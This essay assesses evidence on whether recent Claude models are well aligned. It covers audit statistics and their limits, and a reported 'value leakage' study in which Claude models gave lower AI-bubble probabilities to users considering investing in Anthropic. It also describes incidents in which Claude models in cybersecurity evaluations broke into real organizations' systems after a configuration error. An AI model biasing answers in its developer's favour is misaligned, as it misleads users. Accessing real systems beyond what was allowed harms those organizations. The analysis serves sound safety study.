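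If training had strengthened a single general concept of good conduct, respect for limits and refusal of malicious requests would probably have improved together. The results fit better with several loosely connected tendencies. Similarly, in the OpenAI data, a model's score on one alignment evaluation only weakly predicted its score on another. The blogger thezvi argues in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5* that every change to a model generalizes, so fixing one problem often creates another. He thinks developers therefore need solutions that address many problems at once, and that this becomes more feasible as models improve.

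The audit results still support the optimistic view, since they cover many situations and show a large improvement. *Claude Opus 5.5 non attaccherà nessuna azienda*, an Italian news report from Punto Informatico, cites Anthropic's figure that Opus 5.5 tries to get around its instructions 85% less often than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and infers that the model is very unlikely to break out of a test environment and attack real companies. A relative figure can't establish that. If the earlier rate had been 1 in 1,000, an 85% reduction would still leave 150,000 failures in a billion uses.

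The audit also differs from the random sample in the reliability calculation because Anthropic chose the scenarios to look for problems. This makes them harder than ordinary use, but it is unclear what they miss. The company has widened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, but says the tests still have limits. Outside confirmation is also scarce. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but it focused on the model's ability to speed up AI research and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

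Tests for flagrant harm can miss smaller failures in released models. Evans describes a study of what his team calls "value leakage" in Claude and GPT models that had no further training. When users asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models tended to give a lower probability if the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic. The answer did not shift in the same way for Google or OpenAI. Claude sometimes mentioned a conflict of interest in its reasoning, but not that it would bias the estimate. If this bias came from training the model to identify as Anthropic's assistant, it would be another case of training for a wanted trait also producing an unwanted one.

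### The breaches of real organizations

The most serious evidence from outside a simulation comes from cybersecurity evaluations that were meant to be simulated. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during such evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released products.

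It is unclear how much these incidents reveal about the models' values. In a cybersecurity evaluation, a model is told to break into computers. If it believes the computers are simulated, it is doing what it was asked, and the people who set up the test are mainly to blame. But if it had good evidence that the targets were real and continued anyway, it was ignoring a limit that a careful human tester would respect. One incident can fit both descriptions, for example if a model noticed a strange address and accepted a convenient explanation for it. A model's written reasoning can help distinguish these cases, though it may leave out what led to the action.

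People could also disagree about what a well-behaved model should do. Dalrymple argues that a good AI should treat simulations as real, because no AI can be confident that it isn't in one. By that standard, the false assurance is a poor excuse. But a model that followed the standard strictly would refuse to attack anything in a security test, so developers could not measure its capabilities. Training on good conduct can't determine which behaviour spreads to this situation unless the developer has decided which one it wants.

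A failure rate depends heavily on which transcripts researchers count. Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of about one per 47,000. After discovering a fourth that this search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. It found no others of similar or worse severity, so the rate there is about one per 120 million.

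The larger scan is good evidence that such breaches are rare across Anthropic's testing and training, but its first stage looked only for signs of internet access, not for every kind of misconduct. Neither rate measures how often Claude breaks into a real system when it has access and has been told that the system is simulated, which is the most important question here. Measuring that would require counting only the transcripts in which both conditions held.

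Anthropic's confidence has fallen slightly. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, corrected in June, Anthropic (2026) called the risk from misalignment "very low". By September, after the disclosures, it called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" in the card for Opus 5.5, even though that model had the best audit scores yet.
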